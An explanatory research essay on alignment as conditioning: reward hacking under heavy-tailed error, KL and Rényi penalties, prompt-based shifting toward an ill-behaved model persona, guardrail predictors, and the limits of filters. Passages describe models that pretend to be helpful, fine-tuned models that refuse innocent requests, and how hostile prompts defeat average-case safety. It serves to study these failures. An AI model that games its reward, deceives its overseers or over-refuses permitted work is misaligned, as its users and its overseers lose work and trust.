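We can write the reward as the response's true value plus an error. The tilt multiplies the base probability by exp(β·value) × exp(β·error), so it favours an error that raises the reward as strongly as an equal increase in true value. If value and error are independent and normally distributed with the same variance, half of any gain in average reward is a gain in true value. The outcome can be much worse if very large errors are more common than a normal distribution implies.

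Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study heavy-tailed error, where the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential. They prove that some models then achieve arbitrarily high average reward at arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model, with no more true value than the base model. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

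Suppose the base model's probability of giving a response with reward above t is 1/t³, and a fine-tuned model gives a response scoring above a million once in every 100,000 responses. This raises the average reward by about 15, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0003, because the fine-tuned model behaves like the base model nearly all the time. If rewards were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same gain would need a divergence of at least 112. With heavy tails, the tilted distribution can't be normalized, because the average of exp(β·reward) is infinite for every positive β. A real language model has finitely many possible responses, so its rewards have a maximum, but they can follow a heavy-tailed pattern far enough for the same problem to arise.

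The problem can also occur without a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues consider conditioning on a reward above some threshold instead. Suppose the error is independent of the true value and heavy-tailed, with a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value has. Raising the threshold then eventually brings the average true value back to the base model's level, because an extremely high reward is almost always the result of an extreme error. If the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value instead grows without limit as the threshold rises.

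So far, the evidence suggests that reward models have light tails. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha, and the scores looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched for strings of tokens with unusually high scores. The best string was so unlikely that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13, and doing so would raise the average reward by less than 0.03. A stronger search might find worse cases.

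Even if the reward's error has light tails, selecting for high reward may not produce high true value when the error depends on the true value. Suppose the true value is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The reward is exactly right for responses with a value above 1 or below −1, but has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 for mediocre responses between those values. The error averages zero at every true value, but almost all very high scores go to mediocre responses. The average true value of the accepted responses therefore stays below about 1, however high the threshold. Kwa and colleagues, who give this example, think this kind of dependence explains why earlier experiments found that true quality fell under strong optimisation even though reward models seem light-tailed.

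The simplest protection against extreme errors is to bound the reward, and the reward from a safety judge that outputs 1 or 0 is already bounded. Bounding other kinds of reward can distort them. For instance, a stock-trading agent would learn to ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace the KL divergence penalty with a Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to responses that the new model has made much more likely. At order 2, this divergence is the logarithm of the average ratio q(s)/p₀(s) over the new model's responses, whereas the KL divergence is the average of the ratio's logarithm. For the model that gained 15 points at a KL divergence of 0.0003, the order-2 divergence is about 18.

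With a limit on the order-2 divergence, the best model usually gives each response s with a reward above some threshold t a probability proportional to p₀(s) × (reward(s) − t), and gives all other responses probability zero. Above the threshold, the weight on a response grows linearly with its reward instead of exponentially. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a family of distributions that includes many heavy-tailed ones, any limit on this divergence also limits the average reward.

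They tested this by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on rewards made artificially heavy-tailed by raising the scores to powers of up to 10. They used a stronger reward model as a proxy for true quality. Under the KL penalty, the two rewards didn't reliably rise together, while higher-order Rényi penalties made the relationship steadier. The theorem limits how far a flawed score can rise, but it doesn't ensure that true quality rises with it. If the reward scores a harmful response slightly higher than a harmless one, training still favors the harmful response.

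Some scoring errors slow training without changing the optimum. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that if a bad response scores above the model's current average but below the best response, training can stall around it before moving on to better ones.

### Which condition did training teach?

Even if the judge makes no mistakes on the training prompts, the network may not behave as intended on other prompts. The conditioned distribution is defined separately for each prompt, and developers can train on only a small selection of them. The network's behavior on the rest depends on what it has learned from the accepted responses, and several different rules may fit those responses equally well.

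Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Interactions with other approaches*, a post in a series based on *Conditioning Predictive Models*, use the example of training for helpfulness. This training could condition the model on "this is a very helpful AI", but it could instead condition it on "this is an AI pretending to be helpful" or simply "the following text is helpful". All three conditions produce text that the judge accepts, but the resulting models behave differently in situations that training didn't cover, such as one where an AI that had been pretending would see no further reason to pretend.

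If a helpful author and one that only pretends to be helpful would each get a response accepted 99% of the time, then by Bayes' rule an accepted response doesn't change the ratio of their probabilities. More training on similar prompts adds no evidence either way. Distinguishing the two requires prompts on which they would behave differently and a judge that can tell the difference.

Some rewards make the condition clearer than others. A reward of 1 if a camera image contains a cat corresponds to conditioning on a cat being in the picture. A reward for how beautiful people find the image could correspond to conditioning on a more beautiful world, a particular rater's tastes, or an author who wants the rater's approval. A reward for "contains nothing harmful" may be closer to this second kind if the label comes from a person's overall impression, even though it looks like the first. Hubinger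 and colleagues suggest asking people for the probability that a response has a definite yes-or-no property and using the logarithm of that probability as the reward. With β = 1, the potential then equals that probability, as Bayes' rule requires.

We can also condition only on what we can observe. *Conditioning Predictive Models* illustrates this with a camera in a vault. We can condition a predictor on the camera showing a diamond, but not on the diamond being there, and a thief could satisfy the condition by putting a picture of the diamond in front of the lens. Similarly, a judge that reads only the text can select responses that describe a medicine as safe, but it can't ensure that the medicine is safe.

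### What the KL penalty settles

If training converges, the KL penalty determines the model's output distribution on the training prompts, regardless of how the network computes it. The penalty also preserves the relative probabilities that the base model assigns to explanations the judge can't tell apart, such as a sincere author and one who is pretending.

We can't tell from the penalty how the network will generalise. Hubinger and colleagues' "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" is that reinforcement learning from human feedback produces a predictor working under some condition, rather than, say, an agent with its own goals. They think the hypothesis would be well supported if the Bayesian derivation held in practice. But fine-tuned models often lose variety, or refuse innocent requests after training to avoid harm. An exact posterior would keep the harmless responses in their original proportions,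 so these failures suggest that real training may depart from the ideal in other ways too.

Earlier experiments on reward models provide weak evidence in the other direction. Larger language models mostly started with higher true reward, rather than gaining more from fine-tuning. We would expect this if fine-tuning only selects from what the base model already contains, though Hubinger and colleagues admit that other hypotheses might predict the same result.

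The more basic objection is that a language model may not be a predictor of the world. *Conditioning Predictive Models* lists alternatives, including a loose collection of rules of thumb, an agent that tries to maximise its predictive accuracy, and a deceptive agent that predicts well to gain power. A model of any of these kinds could do well on the same training data. The paper describes the predictor view as plausible for current models, but expresses less confidence that it fits models after reinforcement learning.

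*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes a newer, more modest version of the idea, in which a model first learns to simulate many characters, and later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Talking to a chatbot is then something like talking to a character in a story. In a shorter account, the *persona selection model*, Anthropic leaves open whether later training also gives a model goals that don't belong to any character. It also notes that this training grew substantially during 2025 and may make models less like characters as it continues to grow. Selecting a character is close to conditioning, but refining one isn't, because it can produce behaviour that the base model never made likely.

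### A prompt is evidence too

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) describes a language model as a mixture of two kinds of author. The model's probability for a text is αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊, where P₋ is the distribution of an ill-behaved author and P₊ is that of a well-behaved one. In this picture, safety training makes α small.

A user's prompt then changes the weights again. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the ill-behaved author is writing are

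odds after the prompt = α/(1 − α) × P₋(prompt)/P₊(prompt).

Suppose training has reduced α to one in a million, and each sentence of a prompt is ten times as likely to come from the ill-behaved author. After six sentences, the two authors are about equally likely. Reducing α by another factor of 1,000 only raises the number of sentences needed to nine. If the judge from the first example accepted 2% of the ill-behaved author's responses and 95% of the other's, it would reduce the odds of the ill-behaved author by a factor of 47.5. Two sentences of the prompt would more than reverse this, because they would raise the odds by a factor of 100.

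Wolf and colleagues prove more generally that if α is above zero, and the two authors remain distinguishable however much text they have written, some prompt makes the model behave almost as badly as the ill-behaved author. The required prompt length grows only with log(1/α). From tests on Llama 2 models, they estimate that α could be between about one in 66 million and one in 10 trillion, and that a sentence can supply between 5 and 20 units of evidence, measured in natural logarithms. With those numbers, one to six sentences would make the odds even.

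The same reasoning explains some defences. A fixed instruction to behave well, placed before the user's text, is evidence for the well-behaved author, and the contrary evidence needed to outweigh it grows in proportion to the instruction's length. Each refusal the model writes in a conversation is further evidence for that author, which makes later misbehaviour less likely. Choosing the best of n responses adds only log n to the contrary evidence needed.

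This is consistent with the definition of conditioning. If we condition on harmlessness separately for each prompt, with a perfect judge, no prompt can produce a harmful response. A hostile prompt can only make Z smaller, so rejection sampling takes longer. The theorem matters for a fine-tuned model because no judge checks its responses to new prompts, so training must already have shifted the weights far enough.

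How far the theorem applies to real models depends on its assumptions about the mixture. The strong assumptions are that the ill-behaved author stays ill-behaved after every possible prompt, and that additional text keeps providing evidence at a steady rate. Assuming a mixture in the first place adds almost no restriction, because any distribution can be written as a mixture of two others. Safety training might change the authors themselves instead of their weights, for example by teaching the model to recognise and refuse a whole class of requests, and reweighting two fixed authors can't represent that change.

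Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to extract such components from a real model. In their experiments, they used a separately fine-tuned model with the unwanted behaviour as a substitute for the ill-behaved author. The chat model shifted towards it at about the rate the formula predicted. This is evidence that prompts can shift a model in this way, but not that the model consists of these two parts. The tests also suggested that safety training makes the unwanted behaviour rarer but also easier to single out, which Wolf and colleagues leave as a conjecture.

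### An honest predictor with a guardrail

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a system that keeps the Bayesian posterior but moves the safety condition out of training. Their predictor learns to estimate the probability that a statement is true, given a fixed set of data. A separate program, the guardrail, uses those estimates to decide whether to release each answer.

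The data distinguish what someone wrote from what is true. A web page claiming that a drug is harmless is recorded as "this source claimed that the drug is harmless", and the predictor has to estimate separately whether the claim is correct. Threats, lies and expressions of self-interest are recorded as facts about their authors, which the predictor has to explain rather than continue. This is meant to keep the predictor from becoming like the authors it predicts.

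Before releasing an answer, the guardrail asks the predictor for the probability of a specified harm H if the system releases it, and again if the system withholds it. It then compares the log-odds:

increase in risk = log-odds(H | release) − log-odds(H | withhold).

If an answer would increase the log-odds of harm by a threshold amount or more, the system gives no answer. For example, raising the probability of harm from 1% to 2% increases the log-odds by about 0.7.

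Training never rewards or penalises the predictor for the effects of its answers, even to prevent harm. The predictor learns to forecast harm, and later datasets may include harm that has occurred. But if training favoured predictors whose answers led to good outcomes, it would select for the ability to influence the world, and a predictor's estimates of harm might become a way to exert that influence.

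The safety theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose answers, after the guardrail has filtered them, still raise the risk of H by more than an agreed limit. That chance is at most

C_bad × R_shell.

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training loss. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. The proof takes a few lines, and nearly all the difficulty is in showing that both numbers are small.

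Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. If a mental-health chatbot could cause a certain harm only by getting past the guardrail 100 times with each of 100 users, and each mistake had an independent probability of 1%, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. This is an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. The estimate is probably far too optimistic for a neural network, since a single flaw in how it classifies conversations as harmless could cause all 10,000 mistakes.

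The argument also rests on several other assumptions:

- Some procedure can reliably separate claims from facts in the data. The paper states what it must achieve but gives no algorithm.
- The training objective has the exact posterior as its only optimum, covers questions about harm, and contains no signal that depends on the consequences of answers. The last condition is hard to verify from a model's behaviour.
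- The data contain enough information for the exact posterior to recognise the relevant dangers.
- With the exact posterior, the guardrail keeps the total risk over a whole deployment below the limit. This doesn't follow from checking answers one at a time, because many small increases can add up.
- People have specified the right harm H. Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition able to withstand optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself, but they need H only for the guardrail and the analysis, not as a training goal.

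The theorem doesn't cover deliberate misuse, hostile prompts, ordinary mistakes caused by too little data or computation, or agents built on top of the predictor. A network might also encode knowledge that it can't express in words, which the proposal only partly addresses. Experiments that find many dangerous predictors could show that R_shell is too large, but experiments couldn't establish that it is small.

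A guardrail is still a judge and can make the same mistakes. Even without the rest of the proposal, though, it has the advantage that it can withhold an answer instead of looking for another. With the error rates from the first example and a prompt where 90% of candidate answers are harmful, a conditioned model gives a harmful response 16% of the time. A system that draws one answer and withholds it if the judge rejects it gives a harmful response to only 1.8% of requests, but gives no answer to 89%. If a user can resubmit the request until an answer gets through, this amounts to rejection sampling, and the answer is again harmful 16% of the time.

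## What approximation error leaves of a safety guarantee

A model conditioned exactly on "contains nothing harmful" would never produce harmful output, provided the judge never errs. Real models and samplers only approximate that distribution, so they may produce harmful output even with a perfect judge. How often they may do so depends on the sense in which they are close to the distribution.

### From divergence to failure rate

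The conditioned distribution σ gives unacceptable responses zero probability. A model within total variation distance δ of σ therefore writes an unacceptable response with probability at most δ. A model reaches this limit if it puts δ of its probability on unacceptable responses and keeps the acceptable ones in the same proportions as under σ.

For the mass-covering divergence, KL(σ‖q), we can sort all responses into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Merging responses into groups never increases a KL divergence. The acceptable group has probability 1 under σ and 1 − f under q, so

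KL(σ‖q) ≥ −log(1 − f).

A divergence of ε permits a failure rate of up to 1 − e^(−ε), which is roughly ε when ε is small. The lowest divergence in Zhao and colleagues' comparison of training methods was 0.47. Their target was graded, but with a yes-or-no target, that divergence would permit a failure rate of up to 37.5%.

The mode-seeking divergence, KL(q‖σ), is infinite if any chance of failure remains, so here the target has to be a tilt, which itself fails with some small probability g. The same grouping then gives

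KL(q‖σ) ≥ f × log(f/g) + (1 − f) × log((1 − f)/(1 − g)).

Suppose the tilt fails once in a million responses, and the trained model's KL divergence from it is 0.1 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms). Setting the right side to 0.1 and solving for f gives about 1.2%, so the trained model could fail about 12,000 times as often as the tilt.

The table converts these limits into failures per billion responses:

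| Distance or divergence | Total variation | KL(σ‖q), conditioned target | KL(q‖σ), tilt that fails once in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 million | 95 million | 11.9 million |
| 0.001 | 1 million | 1 million | 226,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,718 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1 | 1 | 1,045 |

The last column never falls below 1,000, because the tilt itself fails that often. A stronger tilt lowers this minimum but does little to reduce the possible failure rate of a model that is 0.1 nats away. Even if the tilt failed only once in a trillion responses, the model could still fail 0.47% of the time, because the KL divergence depends on the ratio f/g only through its logarithm.

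*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves a general version of this. Within a fixed KL divergence, a new model can raise the probability of an action from a tiny δ to order 1/log(1/δ). Within a fixed χ² divergence, it can raise it only to about √δ. The χ² divergence of q from σ is the average of (q(s)/σ(s) − 1)² over the target's responses, so it increases much faster than KL divergence as the ratios grow. A χ² divergence of 0.1 from the one-in-a-million tilt permits a failure rate of about 0.03%, and the same divergence from the one-in-a-trillion tilt permits about 3 in 10 million.

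Small errors at each token also add up. The KL divergence over a whole response is the sum of the average divergences at each token, so 10⁻⁴ nats per token becomes 0.1 nats over 1,000 tokens. Limiting failures to one in a billion through KL(σ‖q) would require an average of at most 10⁻¹² nats per token for a response of that length.

All these figures are upper limits. A model that never writes anything harmful could still be far from the target just because it prefers shorter answers.

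### Membership errors and distribution errors

For a yes-or-no property, we can separate the two kinds of error exactly. Let q_ok be the model q conditioned on its response being acceptable. Then

KL(σ‖q) = −log(1 − f) + KL(σ‖q_ok).

The term −log(1 − f) measures membership errors (responses outside the acceptable set), and the other term measures distribution errors (acceptable responses in the wrong proportions).

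An exact check of the finished response removes all membership errors. If the sampler discards failed responses and tries again, its output follows q_ok, and it needs 1/(1 − f) tries on average. At a failure rate f of 1.2%, that is about one extra try for every 80 responses. If the system withholds failed responses instead, 1.2% of requests get no answer. Neither option reduces the distribution errors.

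Rohatgi and colleagues give an example in which the error distorts the distribution but never breaks the property. In the abc model with the property "contains no c", they use a twist that is exact except after an a, where it is too high by a factor of 1 + ε_V. A sampler that follows this twist never writes a c, so every string passes the check, but with a 10% error it picks the letter a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. By a normal approximation, the total variation distance from the target is about 0.19 for 100 letters, 0.55 for 1,000 and 0.98 for 10,000, where the two distributions hardly overlap.

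They also trained twists for this task and used the exact judge for the last letter. Both VGB, their backtracking sampler, and the sampler that only follows the twist then produced only acceptable strings. VGB's distribution was closer to the target, and its advantage grew with string length.

In a chatbot, a distribution error might mean too many stock refusals, but if the judge is imperfect, the error can also cause harm. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts some harmful responses, which make up 0.1% of the conditioned distribution. A sampler that produces them 50 times too often raises their share to 5%, and checking the output with the same judge won't catch any of them.

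The theorems about VGB bound different errors. The main theorem assumes an exact judge, so the walk never reaches an unacceptable finished response. Its bound on total variation distance therefore covers only errors in how probability is distributed among acceptable responses.

The coverage theorem doesn't need an exact judge, but it only limits how much rarer typical good responses can become. It doesn't limit how much more common bad responses can become, which a safety guarantee must do. If the good responses had only the earlier minimum of 1/192,000 of their target probability, a sampler could write them about 5 times in a million and write harmful text the rest of the time. Coverage is useful to someone who can score finished responses, and Rohatgi and colleagues suggest drawing many and keeping the best.

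### Averages that hide failures

A model that fails once in a million responses on average may fail at that rate on every prompt, or it may fail every time on one prompt in a million and never on the others. An attacker will look for such prompts, and Angell and colleagues' paraphrases suggest that rewording a request can be enough to find one.

Limits on divergence have the same weakness. If KL(σ‖q) averages 0.001 over prompts, the average failure rate is at most 0.1%, but on one prompt in 1,000 the divergence could be 1 and the model could fail 63% of the time.

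Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, limit an average of this kind without changing the model's weights. One learned model scores each response's helpfulness, and another scores its harmfulness, or cost. They maximise the usual KL-penalised reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. The solution is a tilt by

reward(s) − λ × cost(s),

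where λ is a price on harm that is the same for every prompt. Raising λ never increases the tilt's average cost, so a binary search on a set of calibration prompts can find the lowest price that meets the limit.

Using the same penalty λ for every prompt can leave failures concentrated on hostile prompts. Suppose harmful responses score 1 on the penalized measure, other responses score 0, and all have the same reward. The base model fails 99% of the time on the 1% of prompts that are hostile and 1% of the time on the rest. To limit failures to one in 1,000 overall, e^(βλ) has to be about 900. The model then still fails on about 10% of hostile prompts, but only about once in 90,000 responses to other prompts. Anyone who sends only hostile prompts therefore gets failures at about 100 times the permitted average rate.

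Chittepu and colleagues prove that the estimated Lagrange multiplier is close to the correct one under several assumptions. It is reasonable to assume that the scores are bounded and that some model can stay strictly within the limit. But the proof also assumes that the calibration prompts are independent draws from the same distribution as real prompts, which stops being true once attackers choose the real prompts.

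They also assume that the average cost changes with λ at no less than some minimum rate. The theorem's bound on the error in λ is inversely proportional to that minimum rate, so a strict limit on failures weakens the bound. With a yes-or-no cost, the rate is β times the average of f(1 − f), which is at most about β × 10⁻⁶ if failures are limited to one in a million.

The theorem's constants are also enormous. With scores between −1 and 1, a multiplier of up to 2 and β = 1, reducing one of the error terms to 0.1 takes about 7 × 10¹¹ sampled responses per calibration prompt. The theorem therefore guarantees little about calibration at a realistic scale, although the search can still work well in practice.

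In tests with 3-billion-parameter models, choosing the best of several responses met the safety limit at the calibrated value of λ. The theory doesn't strictly cover this method, because it only approximates the tilt. Chittepu and colleagues describe the token-by-token version as a heuristic. GPT-4o-mini's harmlessness ratings of the best-of-several responses barely changed with λ. The researchers suspect that its ratings don't clearly separate harmlessness from helpfulness, because the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned scores.

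### Limiting how often safety degrades

In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) consider a developer who wants to keep a safety-trained model safe while fine-tuning it on a new task. They take a fixed set of prompts with safe answers and measure how much the log-probability of each safe answer has fallen compared with the reference model.

A limit on the average fall in log-probability doesn't prevent large falls on some examples. If the average fall is at most 0.01, log-probability can still fall by more than 0.1 on nearly 10% of examples. That 10% ceiling assumes that log-probability doesn't rise on any example. In practice it rises on some, and these gains can cancel out losses, so even an average of zero is compatible with severe losses on half the examples.

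They therefore use a chance constraint, which requires that the log-probability fall by more than 0.1 on at most 5% of the examples. A gradient-based algorithm can't use a count of violations directly, so they replace the count with a function that is never smaller. In their main experiments, this function equals ten times the fall, or zero if the log-probability has risen. The method therefore limits the average fall, with rises counted as zero, to 0.005. This guarantees the 5% limit, because if more than 5% of the examples fell by more than 0.1, the average would exceed 0.005. The constraint is still a limit on an average, but gains on some examples can't offset losses on others.

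The guarantee covers only the 5,000 examples in the set, and it strictly holds only when gradients are exact, whereas training estimates them from small random batches. It also preserves the probability of just one safe answer per prompt. If a long answer has a probability of 10⁻³⁰, preserving 90% of that barely restricts what else the model writes.

To test the method, Entesari and Fazlyab fine-tuned three models on data in which half of the 1,000 examples were harmful. A classifier then judged their responses to 700 new harmful prompts. These are the shares it labelled harmful when the new task was to classify the sentiment of short texts:

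| Model | Reference model | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 35% | 55% | 34% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 55% | 67% | 54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79% | 91% | 78% |

The constraint only limits degradation, so it prevented the increase in harm but could not correct the reference models, which were already very harmful by this measure. For the last two models, the initial safety training had raised the harmful share, from 43% and 55% respectively.

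### Does reweighting always leave some harm?

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, call training support-preserving if, like a tilt with finite β, it leaves every possible response some probability. They prove that if the base model can produce harmful responses and training multiplies the probability of each by a positive factor, some chance of harm remains. The assumption is realistic for ordinary language models, but the theorem doesn't determine how large the remaining chance is, and it could be too small to notice, such as 10⁻³⁰.

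They also consider adding a filter that can query the model only a limited number of times per prompt. They claim that for any such limit, every filter leaves at least some fixed, positive rate of harm. As stated, this is false, because a filter that always returns the same refusal makes no queries and never causes harm.

The claim becomes more plausible if the filter must return one of the model's own responses. Even then, a filter with an exact judge fails only if every response it samples is harmful. If 10% of responses to a prompt are harmful, 16 independent samples are all harmful with probability 10⁻¹⁶.

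Filtering is harder when the filter can't recognise harm. Another of the paper's theorems, given with a proof sketch, assumes that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them. Harmfulness can then depend on a secret key that the model has and the filter lacks. For some such models, every efficient filter that can only query the model stays at least a fixed total variation distance from the conditioned distribution. The filter that always refuses doesn't contradict this theorem, because it has a large distribution error.

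Dutt and colleagues build on *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025), which shows under standard cryptographic assumptions that filtering either prompts or responses can be computationally intractable. Ball, Gluch and colleagues conclude that developers can't align a powerful model by attaching separate filters to it. A hidden key is a realistic assumption if a user and a model exchange coded messages, but much less so for instructions that any competent reader would recognise as dangerous.

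Another theorem covers filters that learn about the model only through m averages over its responses. For some distributions, it gives a minimum harm rate of order d/m, where d measures how complicated the set of harmful responses can be. This minimum shrinks towards zero as the filter uses more averages.

In the experiments, a filter used a keyword score to choose the least risky of several responses. As the number of responses rose from 1 to 16 to 64, the share of harmful responses fell from 42% to 28% to 26% for Llama-3.2-3B, and from 24% to 12% to 9% for Nemotron-3-Super-120B. Dutt and colleagues interpret the levelling off as a harm floor, though they caution that their measurements aren't definitive lower bounds.

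The remaining harm may also reflect disagreement between the two rules, since a separate keyword rule decided which responses counted as harmful. Some prompts may produce responses that count as harmful almost every time. If 99% of the responses to a prompt count as harmful, there is a 53% chance that all 64 samples will. The larger model's share of harmful responses was also still falling between 16 and 64 samples.

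### When the environment also makes random choices

So far we have assumed that the model writes the whole response. But an AI agent, which acts through tools such as a web browser, also receives text from websites, programs and other people. Conditioning on a safe outcome then no longer guarantees one, even with a perfect judge and no approximation error.

Suppose an agent is equally likely to take either of two actions. One ends safely 50% of the time and the other 99% of the time, depending on events outside the agent's control. Overall, the agent is safe 74.5% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it took the riskier action, given a safe outcome, is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.99), or about 34%. An agent that draws its actions from this posterior is unsafe with probability

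0.336 × 0.5 + 0.664 × 0.01 ≈ 0.174.

The conditioned distribution contains only safe outcomes, but the new agent still fails 17% of the time. Conditioning changed the probabilities of both the actions and the outside events, but the agent can reproduce only the change in its actions. Always taking the safer action would reduce the failure rate to 1%.

Russo proves that exact conditioning on success never lowers an agent's chance of success in the same environment. For a single decision, the relative improvement equals the variance of the actions' success rates divided by the square of their average. In the example, the improvement is 10.8%, which raises the safe share from 74.5% to 82.6%.

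The improvement from conditioning is tiny when every action is already fairly safe, which is when developers most want it to work. If the two actions fail 2% and 0.1% of the time, conditioning reduces the overall failure rate only from 1.05% to 1.04%, because a safe outcome provides hardly any evidence about which action the agent took.

Repeating the process helps if the agent collects new experience in the real environment each time. In the first example, each round nearly doubles the odds of the safer action, and after five rounds the failure rate is about 2.6%. When the two actions fail 2% and 0.1% of the time, doubling the odds takes about 36 rounds. Russo also warns that progress could stall if the agent stops trying some actions.

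Approximation error adds to these failures. Russo shows that if a network is trained to imitate successful runs and its average loss exceeds the minimum by ε, its success rate is within √(Mε/2) of the exactly conditioned agent's. Here M is the largest ratio between how often a situation occurs in successful runs and how often the exactly conditioned agent encounters it. M is 1 if the model writes all the text. But if every successful run passes through a lucky situation that the agent encounters only 1% of the time, M is at least 100, and the bound allows a difference of 22 percentage points even when ε is 0.001.

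### Optimism and its remedies

Conditioning on a graded reward can lower the average reward. Suppose one action always earns a reward of 0.5, while a gamble earns 1 with probability 10% and 0 otherwise. The base model chooses each action half the time, for an average reward of 0.3. A tilt over whole runs multiplies each action's probability by its average value of exp(β·reward). At β = 10, this average is about 148 for the certain reward and 2,203 for the gamble, so the agent gambles 94% of the time and its average reward falls to 0.13.

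Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, explains this as optimism about the environment. When we infer actions from a good outcome, the calculation treats the agent as if it could make good luck more likely. A single very good outcome can then dominate an action's soft value, even if most of the action's possible outcomes are terrible. This doesn't happen when each action has only one possible outcome, as when a language model adds a token to its own text.

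Levine's remedy is to keep the environment's probabilities fixed and let only the agent's choices change. Minimising the mode-seeking divergence under this restriction gives a different recursion, which still takes a soft average over the agent's actions but takes an ordinary average over the environment's outcomes. In the gambling example, the gamble's value becomes its average reward of 0.1, and the agent chooses it only 1.8% of the time.

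Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty on the agent's own choices already optimises this corrected objective if it trains on real runs, including failed ones. Imitating only the successful runs reintroduces the optimism.

The correction needs a finite β. Under a strict condition, any action with some risk of failure has an infinite penalty, so if every action carries some risk, they all score the same. With a reward of 1 for safe outcomes and 0 for unsafe ones, the corrected agent in the first example fails 4.9% of the time at β = 5 and 1.4% at β = 10. As β grows, the failure rate approaches 1%, the risk of the safer action.

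Another solution is to condition on something that doesn't depend on luck. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, prove that an agent trained to imitate runs with a certain outcome can reliably achieve that outcome only if it is independent of the environment's randomness. This means that learning that a run had the outcome must not change the probabilities of the environment's random events, given what the agent had done before them. The proof assumes unlimited data and a network that can learn the conditional probabilities perfectly, so more training can't solve the problem.

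The ESPER method sorts past runs into groups so that a run's group is independent of its luck. It then trains the agent to imitate runs conditional on their group's average reward instead of their individual rewards. On a gambling task where the best possible average was 1, ESPER scored 1.0, while conditioning on individual rewards scored −0.02. In Connect Four against a random opponent, the scores were 0.99 and 0.80.

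For safety, this suggests conditioning on "this action has at most a 1% chance of causing harm" instead of "no harm occurred". In the first example, the agent would then always choose the safer action. But the developer has to know each action's risk, and a record without incidents is weak evidence that the risk is low. An action that causes harm 2% of the time has a 13% chance of causing no harm in 100 runs.
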